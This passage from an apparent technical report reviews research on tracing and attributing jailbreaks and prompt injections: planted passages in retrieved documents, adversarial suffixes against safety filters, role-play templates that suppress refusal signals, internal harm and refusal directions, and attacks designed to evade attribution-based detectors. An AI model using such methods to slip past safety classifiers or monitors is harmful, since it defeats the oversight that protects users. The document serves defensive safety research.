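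Removing the traced passages provides better evidence that they caused the answer. In the TracLLM experiments with three planted instructions, the attack succeeded on 77% of the MuSiQue questions, and on 3% after the researchers removed the five passages that TracLLM identified. With false facts planted in HotpotQA, success fell from 68% to 19%, close to the 17% of responses that contained the "wrong" answer even without planted text. The amount of text removed cannot explain the drop on MuSiQue, because each document has more than 100 passages and removing five at random would usually miss all the planted ones.

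Both papers consider adversaries who know the tracing method. The TracLLM paper relies on its proof and on results for 13 existing attacks, none of which targets TracLLM. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace more directly, with planted passages optimised to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention. The passages produced the wrong answer in 94% to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace still ranked the planted passage first in all of them. However, the optimisation targeted average attention instead of AttnTrace's own score, and each document contained only one planted passage. Self-citation was easier to mislead. GPT-4o found 88% of the false facts in HotpotQA, but only 55% when the planted passages also discouraged it from citing them.

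Tracing can also be used to select the text a detector reads. DataSentinel, a detector of planted instructions, flagged every long document, including harmless ones. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of harmless documents and missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on their type. This might also remove some detector-only features. If a passage affects only the detector, the generator should give it little attention, so the detector would never receive it. Misleading words in the same passage as the harmful ones would still reach the detector.

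### One deletion on the filter, another on the generator

An ordinary prompt is much shorter than these documents, and removing a few words can change the meaning of the rest. In *Explain-Delete-Defend* (2025), Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac took harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and added suffixes of up to 20 tokens, which an optimisation program had chosen to make a model comply. They used SHAP on such prompts, first with a safety classifier that filters prompts and then with a generator, Vicuna-7B.

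A defence called erase-and-check can catch harmful requests that have a suffix added to get them past a safety filter. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on every shortened prompt. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the suffix is no longer than the limit, one of the versions is the original request, so the suffix can't hide a request that the filter would have flagged by itself. This guarantee requires running the filter many times, so researchers wanted a version that needs less computation.

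Djema and colleagues replaced all these runs with one deletion. They computed SHAP values for the "safe" score of the filter, a small DistilBERT model, then deleted the tokens with the highest values and ran the filter again. These tokens raise the "safe" score most, so a detector-only feature should be among them. When they deleted 15% to 25% of the tokens, the filter caught fewer than 40% of the prompts with suffixes of eight tokens or more. With 20-token suffixes, detection levelled off at about 75% once they had deleted roughly half the prompt. A randomised form of erase-and-check, which tries 30% of the shortened prompts, kept detection above 90%.

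Chance is a serious alternative explanation when half the prompt is deleted, because a random deletion would also remove about half of the suffix. Djema and colleagues report no random-deletion control. They compare SHAP with leave-one-out, which reached only about 30% with the same amount deleted, so the amount alone doesn't explain SHAP's result. But leave-one-out is a poor substitute for a random control, because they suspect it often removed words from the harmful request itself, and a method that does this could easily do worse than chance. They also measured detection only on harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged any text with half its words missing would have scored 100%.

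Djema and colleagues tested the generator, Vicuna, by deleting the tokens with the highest SHAP values and having it answer what remained. Another language model, Llama 3.3, judged whether the answer fulfilled the original request. Deleting 5% of the tokens reduced the rate of harmful answers from 100% to 20%, and deleting 20% reduced it to about 5%. The rate stayed between 5% and 13% when they deleted between 15% and 45% of the tokens.

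#### All 20 tokens in the top 5%

To explain this result, Djema and colleagues report that the top 5% of tokens by SHAP value contained all 20 tokens of the suffix. This is impossible for a prompt of ordinary length, because the top 5% can hold 20 tokens only if the prompt has at least 400. If the request and the suffix have 20 tokens each, the top 5% is two tokens.

The reported figure also falls as more of the ranking is included, to about 70% when half the prompt is counted. It must therefore be the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the suffix, because the share of the suffix found so far can't fall as the list gets longer. In the 40-token prompt, SHAP's first two tokens both come from the suffix, as do about 14 of its first 20, compared with 10 expected by chance. SHAP does find the suffix, but it separates suffix tokens from the rest of the prompt much less clearly than the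 claim suggests.

#### What a random deletion might have done

Djema and colleagues report no random control for the generator either, and here it matters even more. An optimised suffix may stop working when it loses any of its tokens. If so, deleting two random tokens from the 40-token prompt would leave the suffix intact, and the answer harmful, in only 24% of cases:

20/40 × 19/39 ≈ 0.24

This is close to the 20% that SHAP achieved with the same number of deletions. With eight random deletions, the suffix would almost never survive. Real suffixes may be less fragile, but without the control we can't tell how much of the fall in harm is due to SHAP.

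*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) shows how much random edits to a prompt can change a response. Its method, ConceptX, gives Shapley-style scores to the meaningful words of a prompt. The scores are based on how similar in meaning a new response is to a chosen text, so a change in wording alone should have little effect. Editing the highest-scoring words to change the sentiment of responses shifted it by 0.252, but random edits still shifted it by 0.131. Editing words that ConceptX identified also reduced the success rate of attacks on a model's refusals from 46% to 24%. ConceptX looks up words in a database of general knowledge, so it would probably give no score to the meaningless strings in an optimised suffix.

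#### Compliance features, and why the filter was harder

The deletions on the generator seem to have mostly removed compliance features. Most of the top-ranked tokens came from the suffix, which the optimisation program had chosen to make a model answer, and the request remained largely in place. A generator that has lost its compliance feature should refuse, while one that has lost the content of the request should answer a different question. Counting refusals would therefore test this interpretation, but the judge in this experiment gave refusals and irrelevant answers the same label.

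Djema and colleagues conclude that, when applying attribution, the choice of model matters more than the choice of method. But the test on the generator is easier than the test on the filter. In the worked example, harm needs both a and b, and c hides it from the classifier. Deleting either a or b succeeds on the generator, but only deleting c succeeds on the filter, so even a random deletion would do better on the generator.

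The suffixes in the filter test might not be detector-only features, because Djema and colleagues do not say whether the optimisation program targeted the filter or the generator. If the same suffix misled the filter and made the generator comply, it was a compliance feature. To find out, one would compute SHAP values for both models on the same prompts, compare them token by token, and check whether deleting the tokens that matter only to the filter leaves the generator's output equally harmful.

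### Which words lead the generator to answer

One can also attribute the choice between answering and refusing directly, by using the first word of the response. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, did this for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They compared models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with chat models from the same families. For the reasoning models, they applied integrated gradients to

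logit("Okay") − logit("Sorry")

and for the chat models to the same difference with the sign reversed. They then divided the important words of each harmful prompt into two groups. Structural tokens are instructions such as "write" and formatting marks such as line breaks, and harmful tokens name the dangerous subject. The table shows the highest structural score divided by the highest harmful score, and the rank of the first harmful token among all tokens. The prompts are grouped by what the reasoning model eventually did.

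| Model | Ratio: prompts refused | Ratio: prompts answered | Rank: prompts refused | Rank: prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1.87 | 2.19 | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning | 3.28 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 3.72 |

The first harmful token ranked higher in the reasoning models than in the chat models, but the strongest structural token outweighed it by a wider margin. Yang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models begin with "Okay" because they give more weight to the instruction to write something than to the danger of the subject. In this report's terms, the instruction words act as compliance features, though a word like "write" also helps determine what the prompt asks for.

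The table makes the comparison between reasoning and chat models look clearer than it is. Reversing the target reverses the sign of every integrated-gradients score, and Yang and colleagues don't specify whether they used absolute values. If they didn't, the highest score is the strongest push towards answering in the reasoning models but towards refusing in the chat models. Using the same target for both would avoid this problem.

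For the reasoning models, the ratio was also nearly the same whether the model eventually refused (3.28) or answered (3.50). Most responses began with "Okay" or "Alright", even those that ended in a refusal. The logit of the first token is therefore a poor predictor even of compliance in these models.

The first token can still affect what follows. When Yang and colleagues forced the response to begin with "Safety", the rate of unsafe responses to a set of harmful requests fell from 49% to 20% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Strengthening an internal signal linked to refusal had a similar effect when applied at the same position. They did not try a neutral first word, so part of the drop could come from the absence of "Okay" rather than the presence of "Safety".

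### The judge as another classifier

Yang and colleagues measured unsafe responses with Llama-Guard-3-8B, so their proxy for h was itself a safety classifier. If the word "Safety" made a response look safer to the guard, the measured harm would fall even if the real harm did not. The refusal phrases that Feng and colleagues tested had only a small effect of this kind on the same guard. This error is unlikely to explain drops of 29 and 33 percentage points, but it could easily distort a smaller difference.

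Early judges were much less accurate. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them with human ratings of 1,361 responses to harmful requests, which used 17 techniques for getting past a model's refusals. Five people rated each response, and the human score is the median of their ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the 17 techniques by effectiveness matches the human ranking.

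| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| PAIR | 0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, with rubric | 0.012 | 0.846 |

The simplest judge counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, so it overstated harm by nearly half the scale and tended to misrank the techniques for overcoming refusals. Souly and colleagues found that many responses did not refuse but contained nothing useful, because these techniques often make the model less capable. A compliance feature can therefore increase the number of answers while making each one less harmful. If the judge only checks for refusals, attribution would score the feature as if every answer were fully harmful.

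The StrongREJECT judge scores refusal and usefulness separately:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a language model rates how specific and how convincing the response is. If a developer attributes the two factors separately, features that overcome refusal should affect the refusal factor, and features that make the answer more useful should affect the ratings.

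Newer judges still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on two sets of responses labelled by people. JADES did best. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and checks how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one set and 95.2% of 330 in the other, and it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the harmless ones. The StrongREJECT rubric came second. JADES's developers created the first set, but JADES also led on the second.

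The second set contains no refusals, and people labelled only 73 of its 330 responses as harmful. A judge that called everything harmless would therefore be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench, a judge that gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%. Judging by Mu's figures, it flagged about 85 responses, about 30 of them harmless. The human labels are also imperfect. Agreement between annotators on the first set was 0.823 (Krippendorff's alpha).

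The lowest harm rate in Djema and colleagues' deletion results, about 5%, is similar to the share of harmless responses that JADES wrongly flagged. If their judge makes errors at a similar rate, the real harm rate could have been close to zero, and small differences between deletion levels might come from judging errors. They don't report comparing their judge with human labels.

#### Errors that depend on the feature

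Suppose that a share p of the generator's answers is really harmful. The judge recognises a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. The measured harm is then

s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose removing a feature changes the true rate of harmful outputs from p₁ to p₀ but doesn't change the judge's true positive rate s or false positive rate f. The measured difference is then (s − f) × (p₁ − p₀). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.06, that is 84% of the real difference. The judge's errors therefore make the feature's effect look smaller, but they can't make a feature with no effect appear to have one.

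The problem is worse when the judge's errors depend on the feature. Suppose a phrase in the prompt changes only the tone of the answers. The real harm stays at 10%, but the judge wrongly flags 20% of the harmless answers written in the new tone, instead of 6%. With s still at 0.9, the measured harm rises from 14.4% to 27%. If the phrase also changes the safety classifier's verdict, it is a detector-only feature, but it will look like a cause of harm in the attribution results.

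The phrase can also cause the opposite error, making the judge miss harmful answers. The phrase then seems to reduce harm, and a safety classifier that makes the same mistake appears to be right. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal either error. To detect them, people would have to label samples of answers to the prompt with and without the suspected feature, so that the developer can estimate s and f separately for each version.

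## Harm recognition and refusal inside the model

Judges are slow and make mistakes, so an attribution target inside the generator would help. While a generator reads a prompt, its activations carry signals about whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse. If these signals are separate, one could attribute each to the words of the prompt. Content features should raise the harm signal, and compliance features should lower the refusal signal.

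### Directions for harmfulness and refusal

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Researchers often look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a concept, and the simplest way to find one is difference in means. They run the model on prompts with the concept and on prompts without it, average the activations u at one layer and one token position, and subtract:

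v = mean of u(x) with the concept − mean of u(x) without it

They then scale v to length 1. The projection of a new prompt, u(x)·v, measures how far the prompt lies in that direction. If harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), the direction is (1, 0), and a prompt at (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5. A projection is a simple probe, so it can pick up shortcuts like other probes.

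In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed two directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They measured the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and the refusal direction at a marker that the chat format places after the instruction. Both choices follow earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who showed that adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless prompts, and by Zhao and colleagues, who found that the direction at the last instruction token tracks harm rather than refusal.

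In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in later layers. At layer 27 they are nearly perpendicular, so activations can move far along one with little change in their projection on the other. If the later layers produce a refusal mainly when the refusal projection is high, text that lowers this projection would lead the model to answer even when the harmfulness projection stays high.

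Chua and colleagues measured both projections for three kinds of harmful prompt that had got past Llama's refusals. The table shows the results at layer 27.

| Prompt | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Both, response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |
| Harmful, undisguised | High | High | High |
| Harmful, in a role-play | High | Suppressed | High |
| Harmful, reworded | Suppressed | High | High |
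| Harmful, disguised as code | Near harmless | Near harmless | Moderate |

The role-play prompts are the clear case of harm recognition without refusal. The prompts disguised as code barely register as harmful before the model starts to answer. The reworded prompts are harder to explain because the model answered them despite a high refusal projection. The refusal projection alone therefore doesn't determine whether the model refuses, so an attribution of this projection can miss some compliance features.

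The last column comes from a second pair of directions, which Chua and colleagues computed from the first 32 tokens of the responses. They conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even when it did not recognise the request as harmful. The projections show that the activations contain information about harm, but not that any part of the model uses it. Harmful text may simply produce activations like those of other harmful text.

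HARC, a training method that pushes both projections up on harmful prompts, provides better evidence that the gap matters. It reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same prompts reduced it to 16% and 26% but caused many more needless refusals. HARC's improvement was smallest for requests disguised as code, where success on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts produce little harm signal for the training to strengthen. Unlike the ordinary refusal training, HARC also penalises changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts, so coupling the directions may not explain its whole advantage.

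#### Doubts about what the directions mean

The prompts used to find the directions do not separate harm from refusal, because the model normally refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones. The two prompt-side directions differ only in the token at which Chua and colleagues measured them, so part of the gap could be due to token position.

The response-side directions are a better check because they use different contrasts. The harm direction comes from comparing harmful responses with harmless ones, and the refusal direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful responses. On Llama at layer 27, each aligns with the prompt-side direction for the same concept and is nearly perpendicular to the prompt-side direction for the other. On Qwen at the same layer, the two response-side directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 with each other but only about 0.3 with their prompt-side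 counterparts. The evidence that the two concepts are separate is therefore much less convincing on Qwen.

Chua and colleagues extended the comparison to five model families and reported that the prompt-side separation was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weakest in Mistral and Qwen. But the paper is inconsistent about Qwen, because it also gives prompt-side similarities of only 0.05 to 0.17 across most of that model's layers, which would suggest a clear separation.

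Phrasing is another possible confound, because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat. Wang and colleagues found that AdvBench's phrasing can trigger a probe on the same Llama model even when the content is harmless, so a harmfulness direction computed from AdvBench could also reflect phrasing. This might help explain why the reworded prompts scored so low on harmfulness, since rewording removes the typical phrasing along with the obvious signs of harm.

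### Splitting a head's activation among the tokens

A direction gives one number for a whole prompt. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, made the most direct attempt to divide such a number between a harmful request and the text around it. They compared plain harmful requests with attack versions that add other text, called the template. They kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and answered the attack version. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, 378 passed this filter for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

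The pairs suit the question well because both prompts make the same harmful request, but the model answers only one. But some of the attacks reword the request, which makes it harder to separate the request from the template.

Yin and colleagues traced the refusal direction back through the model's weights to find each attention head's own version of it. They measured a head's activation by projecting its output at the end of the instruction onto that version. They selected heads whose activations differed between harmful and harmless prompts, then checked whether those activations shifted between the plain and attack versions of the harmful prompts. In Llama-3, activations fell under attack in 21 of the 416 heads examined and rose in 17. Another 80 heads distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but their activations stayed about the same under attack. In Llama-2, activations fell in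 20 of 480 heads and rose in 19. The heads whose activations fell were mostly in the first four layers, and those whose activations rose were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

The number of heads in each group depends on the cut-off. Yin and colleagues count a head as shifted if its two activation distributions overlap by less than 0.5. On Llama-3, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed heads and 8 strengthened ones, and a cut-off of 0.6 gives 45 suppressed and 51 strengthened.

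#### Why the split is exact

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens and adds it up, weighting each token by the attention it receives. Let Aₖ be the attention to token k, and let pₖ be the projection of what the head copies from that token. Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the head's projection on harmless prompts. The contribution of token k to the head's standardised activation is

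zₖ = Aₖ × (pₖ − μ) / σ

The attention weights add up to 1, so the contributions add up exactly to the head's activation. The request's share is the sum of its tokens' contributions, and likewise for the template. Unlike deletion, this method doesn't create unnatural prompts.

In the attack prompts, the request's median share was within 0.15 of zero for both groups of heads. The template's median share was about −1.5 for the suppressed heads and +1.5 for the strengthened ones. Yin and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3-70B, where only 40 pairs passed the filter. The request's share was again close to zero for both groups, and the template's was about −4 for the suppressed heads and +2 for the strengthened ones.

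Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks suppress part of the refusal mechanism without erasing the model's representation of harm. They sorted the heads by whether their activation fell or rose under attack, so some difference between the groups was inevitable. The informative result is that the difference came from the template rather than the request, which fits the idea that templates contain compliance features.

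The other half of the conclusion is less certain. If the request contributes almost nothing to the strengthened heads, their activity comes mainly from the template, and they may be detecting the attack's wording instead of the harm. But the template's share could also include information about the request, because after the first layer, the activations at template tokens that follow the request can contain information from it. Placing harmless requests in the same templates could distinguish these explanations. Heads that detect harm should become less active, and heads that detect the template should not.

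#### What happens when the attention weights change

The split is exact only for the attention weights the model used on that prompt. Removing the template would change those weights, and the split doesn't include this effect.

Suppose a head has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, and every token in the request has a projection of 0.5. Without a template, the request receives all of the attention, and the head's activation is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.1 = 3. Now suppose a template takes 60% of the attention and has a projection of 0.05.

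| | Attention | Projection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Template | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.3 |

The template lowered the head's activation by 2.7, from 3 to 0.3, but the split assigns the template only −0.9. The other 1.8 appears as a smaller contribution from the request, because the template drew attention away from the request's tokens. Leave-one-out on the whole template would give −2.7, because it measures how much the template changed the activation, while the split measures where the activation came from.

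The link between the attention heads and a refusal is also approximate, because Yin and colleagues trace the refusal direction through the heads alone. They ignore normalisation and the feed-forward blocks, which hold 60% to 70% of the model's parameters.

#### A detector built on the signal that remains

Yin and colleagues also used the remaining activity to detect harmful prompts. Their detector projects the output of many components onto the refusal direction, standardises the results, and averages the m highest. It flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. No part of the model needs training, but they used labelled prompts to choose the components, m and the threshold.

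They tested the detector on ten datasets and averaged the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, the detector scored 0.888, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard and 0.797 for the model's own refusals. On the other models, it scored between 0.752 and 0.860. WildGuard did slightly better than the Llama-3 detector on all three datasets of attacks, where a signal that survives attacks should help most. The detector's small overall lead came from other datasets, such as ToxicChat.

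The Llama-3 detector flagged 58% of 1,000 harmless OR-Bench requests that models often refuse. This false alarm rate was high, but still lower than the model's own refusal rate of 67%.

The detector doesn't isolate the strengthened heads. On Llama-3 it averages 875 of 1,055 selected components, while the strengthened group contains only 17 heads. Its success shows that harmful prompts remain recognisable under attack but gives little evidence of which heads are responsible.

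Attribution can split the detector's score among the tokens in the same way as a head's activation. For one role-play attack, Yin and colleagues found that words naming the request raised the score on three models, while the template's words had mixed effects. The same method could therefore attribute both the suppressed heads' activation and the detector's score in a single run. A word that lowers the detector's score without affecting the suppressed heads would be a candidate detector-only feature, while one that lowers the heads' activation would be a candidate compliance feature.

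### Restoring a refusal with a few changes

If an attack works by changing a few internal signals, reversing those changes should make the model refuse again. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tests this one prompt at a time with a method called LOCA. LOCA starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and an attack version of the same request that the model answers. It then uses activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state on one prompt with the corresponding part from another.

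The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA first matches their tokens. It stretches the refused request to the length of the attack prompt by repeating activations, or shortens it by skipping some. The chat-format markers after the instruction are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.

LOCA then chooses which token to change and in which direction. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, so that people can try to interpret them. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer on the two prompts. D is zero when the probabilities are identical. For token i and direction v, the estimated effect of a patch is

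(slope of D along v at token i) × (projection in the refused prompt − projection in the attack prompt)

This works like gradient times input, except that the baseline is the refused prompt instead of zero. Suppose D rises by 2 for each unit of a feature, and the feature is 1.5 in the attack prompt and 0.5 in the refused one. The estimated change in D is 2 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −2. LOCA makes the patch with the largest estimated reduction, runs the model again, recalculates all the slopes, and repeats.

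On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed six changes on average to restore the first token of the refusal. On the other three models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, it needed about 9 to 12, and on some of them it worked reliably only in later layers. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to the task, often failed even after 20 changes. Both average the slopes over all tokens and choose every change at the start. When Kumar and Ahuja gave LOCA the same limitations on Gemma-2-2B, it performed worse.

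The first-order estimate was fairly accurate. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the estimated and actual changes in D had a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest in the earliest layer tested.

#### Which tokens LOCA changes

In early layers, LOCA mostly changes activations at tokens in the user's message. By the middle layers, it makes more of its changes at punctuation and at the markers after the message, which suggests that information relevant to refusal has moved there. The activation at a full stop in a middle layer may contain information from any of the words before it, so patching it doesn't show that the full stop itself made the model answer.

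For one role-play attack, two patches at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that is normally active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature associated with requests for code. This explanation is easy to understand, but the one at layer 3 is not. It needed five patches, to features that Kumar and Ahuja linked to generic text, website cookies, chemical companies (twice) and harmless questions. The model finally refused when the last patch strengthened the feature for harmless questions, which Kumar and Ahuja suspect they misread.

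Another result makes it harder to treat the patches as explanations. On Llama, LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the two messages at random. The difference between the two projections is meant to limit LOCA to signals that the attack changed. With random matching, the difference also reflects the mismatch between unrelated tokens, yet the patches still restored refusals. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens of a refused request carry a similar safety signal, so any of them can supply it. LOCA may therefore be finding places where a patch can restore a refusal, even if the attack didn't remove it there.

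#### Relying on the first token

LOCA counts a refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches that of the original refusal. But in 10% of the successful attacks on Llama and 5.5% of those on Gemma-2-2B, the harmful answer already began with the same word as the refusal. In these cases, LOCA has little to correct, and any method can appear to succeed without changing the rest of the answer.

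Kumar and Ahuja used the HarmBench judge to check complete answers for 50 attacks on Llama. After 20 patches, LOCA left fewer harmful answers than the earlier methods at every layer tested. This supports the comparison between methods, but the average of six changes still depends on the first token.

### Comparing whole attribution graphs

LOCA makes a few changes to single features, while Wagle, Uddin and colleagues look for larger patterns in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026). They represent the model's processing of a prompt as a graph whose nodes are internal features and whose edges show how strongly one feature influences another. An edge's weight is the derivative of the second feature's input with respect to the first feature, multiplied by the first feature's activation.

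They built such graphs for 30 pairs of prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat. Each pair contained a harmless prompt and an attack, and four of the attacks succeeded. Four measures compare the graphs:

- graph deviation, the share of nodes without a match in the other graph;
- safety suppression, the number of features that lose more than half of their activation;
- attack emergence, the number of features that appear only under attack;
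- path rerouting, the average relative change in the 20 strongest paths of the harmless graph, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights.

The table shows how each measure correlated with attack success. The main analysis used layers 0 to 5, and an appendix repeats it with layers 0 to 15.

| Measure | Correlation, layers 0–5 | Correlation, layers 0–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.46 (p = 0.01) | 0.21 (p = 0.26) |
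| Graph deviation | 0.21 (p = 0.26) | −0.12 (p = 0.53) |
| Attack emergence | 0.16 (p = 0.39) | −0.11 (p = 0.56) |
| Safety suppression | −0.13 (p = 0.50) | −0.18 (p = 0.34) |

Three of the four measures did not predict success. The fourth, path rerouting, predicted it in the main analysis, but the correlation was less than half as large, and no longer significant, when the graphs included more layers. Wagle and colleagues attribute this to the networks that extract the features, which reconstruct some of the added layers poorly. But by their own figures, the networks also reconstruct some layers in the main analysis poorly, explaining only 21% of the variance in layer 3 and 44% in layer 5. The rerouting values from the two analyses were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06 across the 30 pairs.

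The evidence for path rerouting is strongest among 11 attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one. The four that succeeded had the four highest rerouting values. If success were unrelated to rerouting, there would be a 1 in 330 chance of this pattern. But Wagle and colleagues chose this group after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new prompts.

#### The larger sample

An appendix reports a larger sample of 500 further pairs, with 42 successful attacks, but it doesn't test path rerouting. The harmless prompt and the attack in each pair were about unrelated topics, so their graphs shared almost no nodes. The software compares only shared paths, and it returned a score of exactly zero for all 500 pairs. Under the printed formula, a path that disappears under attack should score about 1, because it has changed completely.

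The design of the original 30 pairs is also a problem. Each pair compares a harmless prompt with an attack on a different subject, so a change in the graph may come from the new subject or from whatever got the attack past the refusal. Yin et al. avoid this by comparing two versions of the same harmful request, as do Kumar and Ahuja.

#### Removing features did not restore refusals

For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that had increased most. The model did not refuse in any of the four cases. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that targeted interventions improved robustness.

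The attacks may still have had a local cause despite the failure. The three features accounted for only about 15% of the new activation, and a very active feature may have little influence on the output. Redundancy may also have contributed to the failure. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found that some features involved in refusal stay inactive until others are removed, so testing single features can be misleading.

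Several differences may explain LOCA's better results. LOCA chooses features by their estimated effect on the output instead of their activation, and updates the estimate after every change. It can also strengthen a missing signal, whereas switching features off can only remove one. However, the two methods were not tested on the same attacks and the same model.

### The refusal signal as an internal classifier

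A refusal signal inside the model scores prompts, as an external safety classifier does, and can be wrong in the same ways. But text that misleads the refusal signal can get a harmful request answered, which makes it a compliance feature. An external classifier's mistake doesn't change the generator's answer, so the text that causes it is a detector-only feature.

The worked example with features a, b and c shows how an internal signal could help. Harm was h = a·b, and the classifier's score was d = 0.9a + 0.1b − 0.6c. Suppose the generator's refusal signal is

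r = a − b

and the generator refuses when r is above 0.5. With all three features present, r is 0 and the generator answers. The scores for a, b and c on r are 1, −1 and 0. Compared with the weights in d, they identify b as a compliance feature and c as a candidate detector-only feature, without a judge or any generated text.

The shortcut fails when a feature changes the content of the answer but not whether the model answers. In the earlier example, c was a milder request that the generator answered in place of a worse one. There, c may have no effect on the refusal signal, in which case it would score 0 on r and the comparison with d would wrongly mark it as detector-only.

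A harmfulness signal would not necessarily reveal the mistake. The requests disguised as code looked nearly harmless by both prompt-side projections that Chua and colleagues measured, yet a judge counted 35% of these attacks on the original Llama model as successful. One has to compare the answers with and without c to see what it did.

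## When an adversary targets the attribution itself

Apart from the tests of context tracing with passages designed to escape notice, few of the experiments so far involved an adversary who wanted the attribution to be wrong. An adversary might want to hide a manipulated input from a detector that monitors attributions, or hide a model's reliance on some feature from an auditor. Attributions can also help an adversary by revealing which features a classifier depends on. Most of the evidence comes from models that classify images or rows of a table, so its relevance to prompts is partly inferred.

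### Attribution as an alarm

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In an image, the change can be too small to see. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed that such changes often alter the attribution map drastically. They computed each pixel's leave-one-out score for the probability of the predicted class, and found that the scores were more widely spread in altered images than in ordinary ones. They suspect that the alteration moves an image into an unstable region of the classifier, where small changes have large effects.

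They measure the spread with the interquartile range:

IQR = Q(0.75) − Q(0.25)

where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the scores fall. The simplest version of the detector flags an image when its IQR exceeds a threshold. This version fails when the classifier is very confident about its wrong label. ML-LOO therefore also computes leave-one-out scores for neurons in the middle layers, and a logistic regression combines the spreads into one verdict.

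Yang and colleagues trained the regression on 1,000 altered images and their originals and tested it on another 1,000 pairs. The table shows the results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known way of altering images. The last three columns give the share of altered images that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1%, 5% or 10% of the unaltered ones.

| Images and network | AUC | 1% false alarms | 5% | 10% |
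|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The AUCs are all high, but the detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate range from 7% to 98%. These detection rates matter most when altered inputs are rare. If one image in 1,000 is altered, even the CIFAR-10 ResNet detector raises about 12 false alarms for each altered image it catches.

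The results also depended on the training examples. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested the ResNet detector on altered images with a range of confidence levels, its AUC fell to 0.840, while three competing detectors scored 0.62 to 0.65. On low-confidence images alone, the retrained detector reached only 0.711. Those low-confidence images were probably the same ones used in the main test, because one competing detector has identical scores on both. A detector trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack worked well against three other attacks but less well against two more, catching only 4% of the altered images from one of them at a 1% false-alarm rate.

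None of these attacks was designed to evade ML-LOO. Yang and colleagues criticise an earlier detector because an adversary could fool it and the classifier at the same time, but the same objection applies to ML-LOO.

The IQR could also be a poor alarm for text, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest quarters of the scores are. A detector-only phrase might make up five words of a 100-word prompt, whereas an alteration to an image can affect every pixel. If the other scores stay the same, five extreme ones hardly move the quartiles. Even a reliable alarm would show only that the classifier is behaving unusually, not whether the generator's answer is harmful.

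### AmI and the features that people recognise

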